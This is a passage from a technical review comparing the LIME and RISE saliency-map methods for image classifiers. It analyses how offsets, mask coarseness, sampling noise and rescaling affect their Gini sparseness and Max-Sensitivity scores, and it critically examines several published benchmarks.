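where β is LIME's coefficient. In the earlier example, five of 50 superpixels have a coefficient of 0.40 and the rest have 0.02, which gives LIME's coefficient map a Gini index of 0.59. If the average score is 0.30, RISE's formula turns these coefficients into 0.50 and 0.31, and the index falls to 0.05. The two maps rank the superpixels identically. Much of the contrast in sparseness between LIME and RISE therefore arises because LIME subtracts the score with the region hidden and RISE does not.

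An experiment in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) supports this. It separated the formulas of several methods from their usual masks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks. One test hid the least important pixels first, and another hid the most important first. The faithfulness score is the difference between the classifier's average scores in the two tests. With 4,000 or 8,000 random masks, RISE's formula scored 25.6 percent and a linear regression like LIME's scored 25.8 percent. This score depends only on the ranking of the pixels, so the offset does not affect it.

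### How the map responds to a changed image

The formula also explains much of RISE's steadiness. If the same masks are used for an image and its altered copy, each pixel's value can change by at most the mean absolute change in the scores divided by p. If faint noise changes the scores by 0.01 on average, no pixel's value can change by more than 0.02. In the example with an average score of 0.30, the relative change is at most 0.06.

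LIME's coefficient map has a comparable limit as long as the superpixels stay the same, while RISE's limit always applies because its masks do not depend on the image's colours. RISE's limit restricts only how far the method can amplify a change in the scores, so if noise greatly changes the classifier's scores on half-masked images, RISE's map will change too.

### Blur from coarse masks

Smooth masks weaken the pattern and spread it out. After enlargement, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels are nearly always visible or hidden together. RISE therefore gives them similar values even if the classifier uses only one of them.

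If the score rises in proportion to the visibility of a single pixel, RISE's map has a broad bump centred on that pixel. The interpolation formula implies that the bump falls to half its height about 25 pixels from the centre and disappears after about 70. Its peak rises above the offset by a little less than half as much as it would with binary masks, because a smooth mask often dims a pixel instead of fully showing or hiding it.

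A finer grid gives narrower bumps. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports that small hidden areas tend to give more precise maps when an image contains several objects of the same class. But if a cell with a D of 0.10 is divided into four smaller cells whose contributions add up, each has a D of only 0.025. The sampling noise stays roughly the same, so RISE needs about sixteen times as many masks to show the region equally clearly. LIME has the same problem with small superpixels.

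### Sampling noise and the average mask

RISE estimates an average from a limited number of random masks, so even irrelevant pixels get slightly different values. For binary masks, the standard error of such a pixel's value is

√[ (σ² + (1 − p) · μ²) / (p · N) ]

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation of the scores. With μ = 0.30, σ = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the error is 0.0065 for 4,000 masks and 0.0046 for 8,000. Halving it takes four times as many masks.

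The term with μ² comes from the offset. RISE divides by N · p, the expected number of masks that leave a pixel visible, but the actual number varies. With 8,000 masks, a cell is visible about 4,000 times, give or take 45. Cells that happen to be visible more often get higher values, regardless of the classifier's output. Dividing by the actual number would remove this term and lower the error in the example from 0.0046 to 0.0032, without running the classifier again.

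If the score hardly changes from mask to mask, the map shows almost nothing but this unevenness. With a constant score, RISE's map is a multiple of the average of all the masks. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, call this degradation and count a map as degraded if its correlation with the average mask exceeds 0.8. They found it in about 7.4 percent of cases, typically when the object filled almost the whole image. Degraded maps of different images looked nearly the same, as expected if the program used the same masks for each image.

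The average mask is probably uneven because RISE samples a limited number of masks. Qiu and colleagues instead attribute the unevenness to a bias in how RISE generates masks, but the interpolation weights add up to 1, so every pixel is equally visible in expectation.

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE sometimes produces noisy maps, especially for objects of varying sizes. In some of their failure cases, the map highlights important features but also contains background noise. They attribute this noise partly to the limited number of masks.

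Ranking the pixels takes fewer masks than producing a clean-looking map. In Pihlgren and Främling's test, RISE's formula scored 16.0 percent with 50 random masks, 22.9 with 400 and 25.6 with 4,000 or 8,000. RISE's simple average suffers less from a shortage of masks than the regression, which scored only 6.8 percent with 50 masks, probably because it had to estimate about 50 unknowns from 50 scores.

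### Classifiers that no single region can sway

D is small everywhere if the visible half of the image usually contains enough evidence for the class. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, show this with a photograph of several goldfish. At p = 0.5, three runs with different masks still gave different maps after 32,768 masks each. At p = 0.1, the runs agreed, but only near the end. Brunke and colleagues suggest that half-masked images almost always show at least one fish, so the score stays high.

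Suppose, as a simplification, that the photograph contains ten fish, each filling one cell of a 7 × 7 grid, and the score is 0.90 if at least one fish is visible and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected map for binary masks and the standard error in the background with 32,768 masks.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a mask hides all ten fish | 0.1 percent | 35 percent |
| Value on the fish | 0.900 | 0.900 |
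| Value on the background | 0.899 | 0.586 |
| Difference | 0.0009 | 0.31 |
| Standard error | 0.005 | 0.012 |

At p = 0.5, the noise is more than five times as large as the difference, so the fish are invisible in the map. At p = 0.1, the difference is 25 times the noise, but the raw map has a Gini index of only 0.08 because the offset is still 0.586.

A low p does not suit every image. If the classifier recognises an object only when four particular cells are all visible, such as the parts of one large dog, a mask shows all four with a probability of 1 in 16 at p = 0.5 but 1 in 10,000 at p = 0.1. On average, 8,000 masks at p = 0.1 would include fewer than one that shows all four. Sarpong and Commey group RISE with LIME and occlusion as methods whose results depend on which perturbed images they sample, and p is the setting that most directly affects that sample.

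### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Programs usually rescale a map's values to run from 0 to 1 before displaying it. This removes the offset but affects the other causes of flatness differently.

| Cause of the flat map | Effect of subtracting the minimum and dividing by the maximum |
|---|---|
| Offset from the average score | Removed |
| Blur from coarse masks | Unchanged, since a broad bump stays broad |
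| Sampling noise | More visible, and as large relative to the evidence as before |
| Score that hardly depends on any one region | Noise may fill the whole colour range |

The index of 0.80 in the earlier example assumed infinitely many masks. With 8,000 masks, sampling error makes the background uneven, and the minimum is the cell with the most negative error. If the image consists of 49 separate cells and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the other background cells lie on average about 0.01 above this minimum, which is a fifth of the difference between the important region and the background. Subtracting the minimum therefore raises the Gini index from 0.026 to only about 0.5.

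Now suppose the classifier returns 0.90 under every mask, so the map contains no evidence about any region. With 8,000 masks and the same 49 cells, the raw map has a Gini index of 0.006, which correctly indicates that no region stands out. Subtracting the minimum raises the index to about 0.25, although the pattern is pure noise. The stretched heat map will have bright and dark areas that a user could mistake for a result.

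Hatakeyama and colleagues propose a better correction, which computes D itself. It replaces the mask's weight M/p in RISE's formula with

(M − p) / (p · (1 − p))

This calculation uses the same masks and scores, so it takes no additional runs of the classifier. A pixel provably gets the value 0 if showing or hiding it never changes the score. Pixels with positive values support the class, and those with negative values count against it. In one example, the area near a suit has positive values for the class "suit", while the necktie has negative ones.

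This correction does not depend on the single lowest pixel. In the example with 8,000 masks, the absolute values of the corrected map have a Gini index of about 0.67, closer to the 0.80 of the noise-free map. Some noise remains because the proof applies to the average over all masks, so an irrelevant pixel still gets a small random value in any one run. A user has to display the corrected map on a fixed scale, because stretching it to the full range would make the noise visible again.

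Qiu and colleagues' variant, RISE+, takes another approach to degraded maps. It multiplies each score by an inlier score from a second network, which estimates how closely the masked image resembles the training images. On degraded ImageNet cases with ResNet-50, RISE+ improved the deletion score from 0.411 to 0.354. But if the original classifier's score is constant, all the variation in the weights, and therefore the pattern in the map, comes from the second network. RISE+ can then produce a plausible map even though no region affects the original classifier's score more than another.

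### How settings and fill change the map

Brunke and colleagues tested how RISE's map depends on its settings. They made three maps of each image with ResNet-50, each from an independent set of 32,768 masks, and measured the Euclidean distances between the maps as they added masks. They counted a map as converged if the distances fell below 2,000. With the original 7 × 7 grid and p = 0.5, the maps converged for only 389 of 1,000 ImageNet images. They did converge for one photograph of a bull mastiff, but 8,000 masks were not enough to bring every pair of maps below the threshold.

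The figure of 389 depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues set it at the peak of the histogram of distances, so many images were bound to exceed it. They also checked by eye that the threshold gave good results, but it is not a natural boundary between stable and unstable maps.

The distances must come from rescaled maps. A distance of 2,000 over 50,176 pixels is a typical difference of 8.9 per pixel, which is impossible for averages of scores between 0 and 1. If the maps ran from 0 to 255, as pictures do, the difference would be 3.5 percent of the range. Rescaling a map with little evidence magnifies its noise, so the goldfish maps could differ greatly after rescaling even if the raw maps were almost identical. The experiment therefore measures the repeatability of the picture a user sees, so it provides little information about the raw values' repeatability.

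RISE's average approaches a fixed value for every image as the number of masks grows, so the images that failed to converge would have needed more than 32,768 masks to meet the criterion. Using that many may be too slow in practice.

Grid size had no consistent effect on repeatability. Brunke and colleagues compared grids from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 on photographs of a Yorkshire terrier and of pugs. Finer grids separated individual animals better in both cases, but the distance between runs grew in one and shrank in the other. This mixed result is plausible because a finer grid leaves less evidence in each cell but also makes a cell less likely to mix an animal with its background.

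They then varied the fill between black, grey, white, the colour that becomes zero after preprocessing, and a strong blur. They considered only images whose maps had converged, so sampling noise can explain little of the difference between fills. In one photograph, RISE highlighted more people with one fill than with another. In an image of a bird, changing the fill moved the highlight from the left wing to the feet. Using more masks cannot remove this dependence, because each fill defines a different average.

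The results of Brunke and colleagues support the claim that the default settings do not suit every image and that a single map can depend on the fill. Their conclusion, that input perturbation methods are unreliable and should not be used in practice, is broader than these results support. A user can detect both problems by repeating the run with new masks and with another fill, though this takes more computation.

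Hatakeyama and colleagues use the dependence on the fill. Their method, MC-RISE, hides cells with red, green, blue, white or black and produces a separate map for each colour. In one case, a classifier mistook a "priority road" sign for a "no vehicles" sign. The red map showed that covering the sign's centre with red would have raised the score for the correct class, so the missing colour, possibly lost to overexposure, was a likely cause of the error. An ordinary RISE map could not show this because it uses only one fill.

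### Whether a flat map is uninformative

The offset does not change the order of the pixels in a RISE map, even though it lowers the Gini index to 0.03 and makes the map look uninformative. The deletion and insertion tests depend only on that order, and the pointing game checks only whether the highest value lies on the object, so all three give the same result with or without the offset.

RISE can therefore do well on the deletion and insertion tests despite its flat map. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues report better scores for RISE than for LIME on both deletion (0.108 against 0.122) and insertion (0.727 against 0.694). RISE would be unlikely to score this well if its ordering of the pixels were arbitrary.

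The order of the pixels is more useful than their raw values. A value of 0.35 mostly reflects how well the classifier copes with half-masked images in general, and a user cannot tell from it whether the pixel supports the class without also knowing the average score, or D. A single value is therefore uninformative in isolation, as is the whole map when it is degraded. But a map with a small, repeatable pattern on top of a large offset is informative. Two runs with different masks can distinguish such a map from a degraded one, because the pattern reappears while the noise changes.

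### Adaptive sampling

Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that choosing the masks more intelligently could reduce the number needed. A year later, Vasu and Long's *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (2019) introduced IASSA, which concentrates the masks on regions that already look important.

IASSA first moves a window of 45 × 45 pixels across the image in steps of 8 and computes a rough map with RISE's formula. It then adjusts this map with an attention map from a network trained on ImageNet, which relates each part of the image to all other parts with similar features. The regions above a threshold determine where the next masks go. The window and the step can shrink from round to round, which sharpens the map. (The printed formula for the adjustment subtracts the attention term, probably because of a reversed sign, since the text describes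 a combination of the two maps.)

The initial windows could also lower the offset. If the window is the visible part, as the formulas imply, each mask shows only 4 percent of the image. The classifier will fail on most background patches, so the average score is probably much lower than with half the image visible. Vasu and Long do not report the maps' raw values or sparseness, so the size of this effect is unknown.

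They compared IASSA with RISE and LIME on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlined objects.

| Measure | LIME | RISE | IASSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.901 | 0.185 | 0.188 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Overlap with the object's outline (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

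IASSA clearly improved on RISE in the pointing game but not in deletion, and the insertion scores are too close to their maximum to separate the methods. This suggests that the map located objects better without describing the classifier better. The attention map can cause this because it comes from features of a pretrained network and tends to highlight objects whether or not the classifier relies on them.

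The baseline scores also warrant caution because they differ widely from published ones. Petsiuk and colleagues reported pointing accuracies of 51 and 56 percent for RISE on MS-COCO with two networks, about twice the 25 percent in this comparison. LIME's deletion score here is 0.901, whereas they found values near 0.1 on ImageNet. Differences in the classifier or the test may explain part of these gaps.

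IASSA's image-level scores peaked at round 15 of 25 and then declined. Vasu and Long attribute the decline to oversampling. Some maps also contained lines where the window's size and step did not match. Each round took about 0.8 seconds, so reaching the peak took about 12 seconds per image. Adaptive sampling can also reinforce an early mistake, because later masks will rarely test a small but important region that the first rough map missed.

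## What comparisons of LIME and RISE have measured

The most direct comparison of LIME and RISE is a benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026. They scored 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. The classifiers were ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and seven vision transformers of various designs, which divide the image into patches and combine information between them. They had each method explain the class the classifier predicted, and computed the scores with Quantus.

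The table shows the Gini index and Max-Sensitivity for LIME and RISE. A lower Max-Sensitivity means a more robust map.

| Classifier | Gini index, LIME | Gini index, RISE | Max-Sensitivity, LIME | Max-Sensitivity, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.760 | 0.034 | 1.31 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.870 | 0.023 | 1.68 | 0.19 |
| Swin-B | 0.864 | 0.022 | 1.90 | 0.27 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.818 | 0.023 | 1.79 | 0.28 |
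| MaxViT-S | 0.895 | 0.024 | 3.18 | 0.33 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.781 | 0.036 | 1.50 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.775 | 0.033 | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.811 | 0.030 | 1.63 | 0.22 |

On every classifier, LIME's Gini index is 22 to 39 times as high as RISE's, and its Max-Sensitivity is 3.4 to 9.8 times as high.

Nishankar and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether the 11 methods that work on all eight classifiers differed by more than chance would explain. The test ranks the methods on each classifier and compares their average ranks. The differences were significant for both sparseness and robustness (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple tests). The follow-up Nemenyi test counts two methods as different if their average ranks are more than 5.34 apart. For sparseness, LIME had an average rank of 1.12 and RISE came last on every classifier. For robustness, RISE had the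 best average rank, 2.50, and LIME's was 9.88, calculated from the published scores. Both gaps are well above the threshold.

RISE was not the most robust method on every classifier. On ResNet-50, three methods had a lower Max-Sensitivity than RISE: SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, while Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ combine the network's internal feature maps. LIME was the least robust method on five classifiers, but on ViT-B/16 five methods had a higher Max-Sensitivity than LIME.

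### Location and faithfulness

The benchmark also includes the pointing game, which here counts any point inside the object's bounding box as a hit. A randomly chosen pixel scores about 0.6. LIME scored between 0.80 and 0.94, and RISE between 0.68 and 0.92. LIME scored higher on six of the eight classifiers and RISE on one, and they tied on the eighth. Their average ranks, about 4.5 for LIME and 6.7 for RISE, do not differ significantly under the Nemenyi test.

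Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much of each map's total lies inside the object's exact outline, but only for gradient-based methods and the Grad-CAM family. RISE would score badly if its maps kept their offset, because a nearly flat map's share inside the outline is about equal to the fraction of the image the object covers. That fraction averages 18 percent in this dataset.

RISE scored higher than LIME on faithfulness. The Faithfulness Estimate removes 448 pixels at a time and correlates the drop in the classifier's score with the importance of the removed pixels. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.170 and LIME 0.015. RISE scored higher on all eight classifiers, with a mean of 0.11 against LIME's −0.07. Their average ranks differ by 5.4, just over the Nemenyi threshold, but the overall Friedman test narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.055). Nishankar and colleagues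 therefore treat the result as inconclusive.

The benchmark takes the absolute value of every map, which may explain part of RISE's lead. A superpixel that counts against the class then looks like evidence for it, but removing that superpixel raises the score, which lowers the correlation. This hurts LIME, which often has many negative coefficients. It doesn't affect RISE as long as RISE uses probabilities as scores, because its map then has no negative values. Adding the same amount to every pixel does not change a correlation, so the offset does not affect this measure.

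A related measure, Faithfulness Correlation, removes random sets of pixels. Its scores did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.57). LIME's scores ranged from −0.038 to 0.014 and RISE's from −0.041 to 0.020. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so removing it probably changed the score very little. The program used only 20 sets per image. A correlation computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of 0.23, and Nishankar and colleagues report 0.22 to 0.25 across images, so the individual scores look like chance.

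### How much data supports the scores

The paper states that every metric covers all 1,000 images, but two patterns in its tables suggest that some scores come from only about 50.

The first is in the pointing game, whose scores are proportions with two decimals. With 1,000 images, about half the scores should end in an odd digit. For PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1, all 33 published scores end in an even digit, as they would with 50 images, where each hit adds 0.02. With 1,000 images, the chance of this is about one in nine billion.

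The second is in Faithfulness Correlation. If the scores of single images are mostly due to chance, averages over 1,000 images should differ from zero by about 0.007. The published averages typically differ from zero by 0.031, which is the difference expected from averaging about 55 images.

The tables may combine runs on different numbers of images. If the pointing game used 50 images for PVT-v2, RISE's score of 0.68 has a standard error of 0.07, and LIME's lead of 0.18 equals nine images. The differences in sparseness and Max-Sensitivity are much larger and appear on every classifier, so a smaller sample is unlikely to reverse them.

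The size of the difference in robustness is also uncertain, because Nishankar and colleagues used one random seed and only three noisy copies per image, and a few extreme images can dominate an average. For Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16, they found a median Max-Sensitivity of 2.0 but a mean of 18.1 and a maximum of 523. They did not publish medians for LIME or RISE.

The implementation can affect a score as much as the choice of method. Grad-CAM's average Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main benchmark and 0.27 in the closer examination, which used different code and read from a different part of the network. This sevenfold difference is similar to the gap between LIME and RISE.

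### Why RISE's sparseness scores look unscaled

The benchmark's text gives RISE's sparseness as at most 0.13, but RISE's highest score in the table is 0.036. The closest score to 0.13 is Attention Rollout's 0.126. Attention Rollout is a method for transformers that also produces nearly flat maps.

According to the paper, the program rescaled every map to the range 0 to 1 before computing any metric. This would have removed the offset, yet RISE's Gini indices of 0.02 to 0.04 are typical of maps that still have one.

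The Gini index equals the average difference between two randomly chosen pixels, divided by twice the map's mean. If a map runs from 0 to 1 and has an index of 0.03, two random pixels differ by at most 0.06 on average. Almost the whole map would need to have nearly the same value, with only tiny spots near 0 and 1. RISE's enlarged masks cannot produce such spots, because they spread every feature over dozens of pixels. In the earlier example of a classifier with a constant score, even pure noise had an index of about 0.25 after the minimum was subtracted.

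The scores are consistent with unscaled maps. An index of 0.034 requires a map's highest value to be at least about 15 percent above its lowest, and in the two traffic-sign maps that Hatakeyama and colleagues describe, it was about 45 percent above.

The program may have computed sparseness before rescaling, or divided each map by its maximum, the standard rescaling in Quantus, which leaves the Gini index unchanged. Either mistake would be hard to notice with gradient-based methods, because the smallest absolute value in their maps is usually close to 0 and subtracting it changes little.

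If RISE's maps were unscaled, most of the difference in sparseness comes from the offset. LIME's maps might still be sparser once the offset is corrected, but the factor of 22 to 39 would not reflect how selectively the two methods highlight regions.

RISE's masks are also coarse, and its maps are the least sparse of all, so the coarse regions that Nishankar and colleagues warn about cannot explain the gap between LIME and RISE.

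### What RISE's Max-Sensitivity could mean

RISE's robustness scores are hard to reconcile with unscaled maps. In a map with a Gini index of 0.034, pixels typically deviate from the mean by about 6 percent. Even if the pattern changed completely while the mean stayed the same, the relative change would be less than 0.1, but the published Max-Sensitivity for ResNet-50 is 0.33.

The noise may have changed the offset. A relative change of 0.33 would require the classifier's average score on the masked images to rise or fall by about a third. The benchmark would then mainly measure how the classifier reacts to noisy, half-hidden images, and RISE's pattern could be steadier or less steady than the score suggests.

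The program may instead have rescaled the maps for Max-Sensitivity but not for sparseness. RISE's Max-Sensitivity score would then measure the pattern without the offset. That would make the comparison with LIME much fairer, and the score would be good evidence that RISE's pattern is steadier.

The published tables are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Checking the evaluation code could settle the question, as could computing both metrics on the same RISE maps before and after rescaling.

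### What LIME's scores depend on

LIME's Gini indices of 0.76 to 0.90 are high for a map that keeps all its coefficients. The index was 0.49 for the coefficients from Arteaga's example and 0.41 in Knab and colleagues' results with quickshift. Nishankar and colleagues may therefore have used a version of LIME that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If the nonzero coefficients had an index of 0.5 among themselves, they would cover 20 to 48 percent of the image. But Nishankar and colleagues describe LIME's surrogate as typically a ridge regression, which does not set coefficients to zero, and they do not specify the segmentation or number of masks.

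The number of masks also affects Max-Sensitivity. In the earlier example, the image has 50 superpixels, five with a coefficient of 0.40 and 45 with 0.02, and the scores have a scatter of 0.2. The relative change between two LIME runs on the unchanged image is about 0.14 with 1,000 masks and about 0.57 with 100. If LIME used few masks in the benchmark, a large part of its score could be run-to-run variation.

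Nishankar and colleagues list RISE, but not LIME, among the random methods that used a fixed seed. If the program reset the seed before every map, RISE used the same masks for an image and its noisy copies, which removes much of the sampling noise from its score. If LIME drew new masks each time, its score includes all of this noise.

On six of the eight classifiers, LIME's average Max-Sensitivity is above 1.41, the largest relative change possible between two non-negative maps of equal norm. Some of the maps must therefore have had different norms or contained negative values. Dividing each map by its maximum can easily cause differences in norm. If one superpixel has a far larger coefficient than the rest, the others almost disappear after this rescaling, and the map has a small norm. If the noise lowers that coefficient, the other superpixels become much brighter after rescaling, so the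 map changes greatly even though the noise left most coefficients unchanged.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

Measures of robustness can judge the same change to a map differently, as three cases show. The first two start from the earlier RISE map, which has the value 0.35 on a fifth of the image and 0.30 elsewhere. In the first case, the important region moves to a completely different fifth. In the second, the pattern stays the same but every pixel rises by 0.10. The third case uses the earlier map of a classifier that returns 0.90 under every mask. The 49 cells of this map differ only by sampling noise, which a new run replaces with different noise.

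| Measure | Region moves | Every pixel rises by 0.10 | Noise replaces noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change, raw map | 0.10 | 0.32 | about 0.02 |
| Relative change, minimum subtracted | 1.41 | 0 | about 0.6 |
| Rank correlation | −0.25 | 1 | about 0 |
| Share of the top fifth that stays the same | 0 | 100 percent | about 20 percent |

The relative change of the raw map is largest in the second case, where a user would see no difference in a rescaled heat map. The other three measures are unaffected by the offset and clearly detect the moved region. They also show a large change in the third case, although neither map contained any evidence about which regions matter.

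A low rank correlation can mean that an important region moved or that most of the map is noise, because the order of the background pixels in a nearly flat map is almost entirely random. Noise has less effect on the overlap of the top pixels, as long as the important region stands out from it, but this measure ignores everything below the cut-off. Structural similarity, which Bansal and colleagues used for LIME, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. An offset shared by both maps raises the brightness part of the score, and for low-contrast maps the constants in the formula can make different patterns score as similar.

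### A benchmark in which LIME is flat and robust

LIME's results on PASTA, a benchmark built around human ratings, were almost the opposite of its August 2026 results. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 explanation methods on 1,000 images from four datasets. They used Quantus to compute sparseness and Max-Sensitivity, and 24 people rated the explanations. For one question, the raters compared the explanation of an image with that of a slightly altered copy with the same predicted class, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the explanation had changed.

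The table shows results for ResNet-50. FullGrad is a gradient-based method that also uses the network's internal layers, and AblationCAM switches off the network's feature maps one at a time.

| Method | Gini index | Max-Sensitivity | Change seen by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.12 | 0.49 | 3.78 |
| FullGrad | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.92 | 2.22 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | 1.37 | 2.64 |
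| AblationCAM | 0.71 | 1.44 | 3.07 |

LIME had the lowest sparseness of the methods compared, and on ResNet-50 only FullGrad had a lower Max-Sensitivity. LIME's results were similar on the other two classifiers Kazmierczak and colleagues tested it on, with Gini indices of 0.15 and 0.16 and Max-Sensitivities of 0.50 and 0.58. They tested RISE only on lists of concepts such as "wheel" or "beak", so PASTA does not compare LIME's saliency maps with RISE's.

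The appendix specifies that the Gini index uses absolute values, but it does not give LIME's settings or explain how the program scaled the maps. The low index of 0.12 most likely comes from an offset. If LIME's coefficients were only normally distributed noise around zero, their absolute values would have a Gini index of 0.41. An index of 0.12 means that most superpixels had similar values well away from zero.

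Rescaling the signed coefficients to run from 0 to 1, as a program might do to draw a heat map, would have this effect. In Arteaga's example, it lowered the index from 0.49 to 0.20. LIME can also produce nearly equal coefficients without rescaling if it uses the Euclidean distance with a narrow kernel and includes the unmasked image among its samples.

An offset would also lower LIME's Max-Sensitivity. The formula in the appendix uses the plain distance between two maps, but a distance of 0.49 over 224 × 224 pixels would mean a typical change of only 0.002 per pixel, so the scores are more likely to be relative changes. With a Gini index of 0.12 and a fixed offset, even a completely new pattern would give a relative change of only about 0.3, less than 0.49, so the offset probably changed too. Rescaling signed coefficients can change the offset, because a new lowest coefficient shifts the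 value of every superpixel.

The ratings support this explanation. LIME and FullGrad had almost the same Max-Sensitivity on ResNet-50, but on that network the raters saw LIME's maps change the most of any method's and FullGrad's the least. People looking at a heat map notice where the colours are, and an offset has little effect on that. However, the two tests also altered the images differently. Max-Sensitivity used random noise, while the raters' images could be cropped, blurred, darkened or distorted. A crop moves the object, so even a good explanation has to change.

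Across all methods, Max-Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the change that raters saw (0.14 with uniform noise and 0.10 with Gaussian noise). Sparseness also correlated only weakly with how easy raters found an explanation to understand (−0.08), and they found sparser maps very slightly harder. All the raters lived in India and were aged 19 to 37, and other groups may have different preferences.

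### Robustness of the ranking in RISE's maps

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem of the offset by using only the ranking of the pixels. They divided each map into its top K percent of pixels and the rest. They then added random noise to the image 100 times and certified a pixel if it stayed in the same group in a large enough majority of the noisy copies. They tested 12 methods on 100 ImageNet images with five classifiers.

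Among methods that compute importance directly for the input pixels, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels at every noise level tested. Layer-wise relevance propagation came second. The share was close to zero for the other methods that pass gradients or scores backwards through the network.

This result is stronger evidence for RISE than its Max-Sensitivity because an offset cannot produce it. The test also used fairly strong noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15, but the certificate covers only much smaller changes, with a total norm of at most 0.10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image would alter each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

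A method can have a high share of certified pixels even if its important region is unstable, because pixels that reliably stay outside the top K percent also count as certified. If K is 10, most pixels could be certified while the highlight moves around within a small area. A second test makes this unlikely for RISE. Anani and colleagues combined four images of different classes into a grid and asked which pixels mattered for one of the classes. With K at 10, nearly all of RISE's certified top pixels were in the correct image, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Removing RISE's certified top pixels also sharply lowered the classifier's confidence.

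Stable maps can be uninformative. When Anani and colleagues applied plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, to the last layer of ResNet-18, the maps showed almost constant grid patterns. These had very high certification rates, but in the grid test they located the correct image no better than chance. RISE has a similar weakness if it reuses the same masks for every noisy copy, because a degraded map would then show the average of those masks each time and count as robust.

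Anani and colleagues attribute RISE's advantage over occlusion to its random masks. RISE's averaging over large, smooth masks may matter as much, since it prevents small regions from changing rank independently of their surroundings. Anani and colleagues also found that all methods became more robust when applied to the last layer, where the maps are coarser.

LIME was not among the 12 methods, so the study does not show how much more robust RISE's ranking is than LIME's. Testing LIME this way would require a rule for ties, because all pixels in a superpixel have the same value and a cut-off at exactly K percent will usually fall inside a superpixel.

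### How meaningless maps score

As a reference point for these scores, one of the dummy maps that Stassin and colleagues tested was random noise, drawn anew each time from values between 0 and 1. Two such maps have a relative change of 0.71, and each has a Gini index of about 0.33. In the August 2026 benchmark, LIME's Max-Sensitivity was at least 1.27 on every classifier, so by relative change LIME would rank as less stable than noise. That ranking is probably wrong. The measure penalises sparse maps heavily when a highlighted region moves or its brightness changes, while two noise maps overlap everywhere and so can never differ by as much.

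RISE's scores of 0.19 to 0.44 are better than those of noise, but the fixed Gaussian blob does better still, with a score of 0. The blob would also pass the pointing game whenever the object's rectangle covers the centre. Robustness is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the method also does well on a test that depends on the classifier. RISE does well on some such tests, including deletion, insertion and the grid test.

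Rankings also depend on the choice of faithfulness test. In Stassin and colleagues' experiments, the random map ranked well on ResNet-50 in two tests that remove important pixels or patches. In another test, the Gaussian blob ranked first on one dataset and last on the other. On VGG-16, all the real methods had nearly the same average ranks in the faithfulness tests. RISE's lead over LIME in a single faithfulness measure is therefore weak evidence unless other tests and other fills confirm it.

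Some evaluations randomise the network's weights and check whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on the classifier. The random map did well on this test because it changes on every run, whatever the weights. Drawing new masks could raise the scores of LIME and RISE in the same way, especially LIME with few masks. Measuring first how much the maps vary between runs with the weights fixed would show how much of the change comes from the weights.

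Stassin and colleagues found no significant correlation on ImageNet between measures from different groups, such as sparseness, robustness and faithfulness. They also cite Li and colleagues (2021), who compared seven saliency methods and found that RISE and Grad-CAM did well on most measures but no method was best on all of them.

### The missing comparison by local Lipschitz estimate

The local Lipschitz estimate would be a useful check because it does not divide by the norm of the map, so a constant offset cannot lower the score. Stassin and colleagues used it for RISE, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it for LIME, but neither study tested both methods. Combining their results would be misleading, because the estimate depends on the scale of the maps and the studies used different images, classifiers and ways of searching for neighbours. The comparison between LIME and RISE in these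 studies therefore depends on Max-Sensitivity.

A new study would have to put both methods on the same scale. If both use the same superpixels and the same binary masks, with half the superpixels visible on average, RISE's pattern is LIME's coefficient map divided by two. If a change in the image alters this pattern but not the average score, RISE's local Lipschitz estimate is exactly half of LIME's, although the two maps highlight the same regions and change in the same way. Hatakeyama and colleagues' correction for RISE would remove this difference because it computes the same quantity as LIME's coefficients.

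## Whether sparseness and robustness must conflict

A map that gives every pixel the same value never changes, so it is perfectly robust but not sparse. A map that always marks the central pixel and nothing else never changes either, and it has the highest possible Gini index. A program can therefore produce maps that are as sparse and as robust as possible without running the classifier. The two properties can conflict only if the map must also be faithful.

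Even a faithful map can be both sparse and robust for many images. If a classifier's score depends smoothly on a dog's head and on nothing else, a faithful map marks the head in both the original and a slightly altered copy. Achieving both is harder when several regions are almost equally important, or when a slight change to the image changes which regions the classifier uses.

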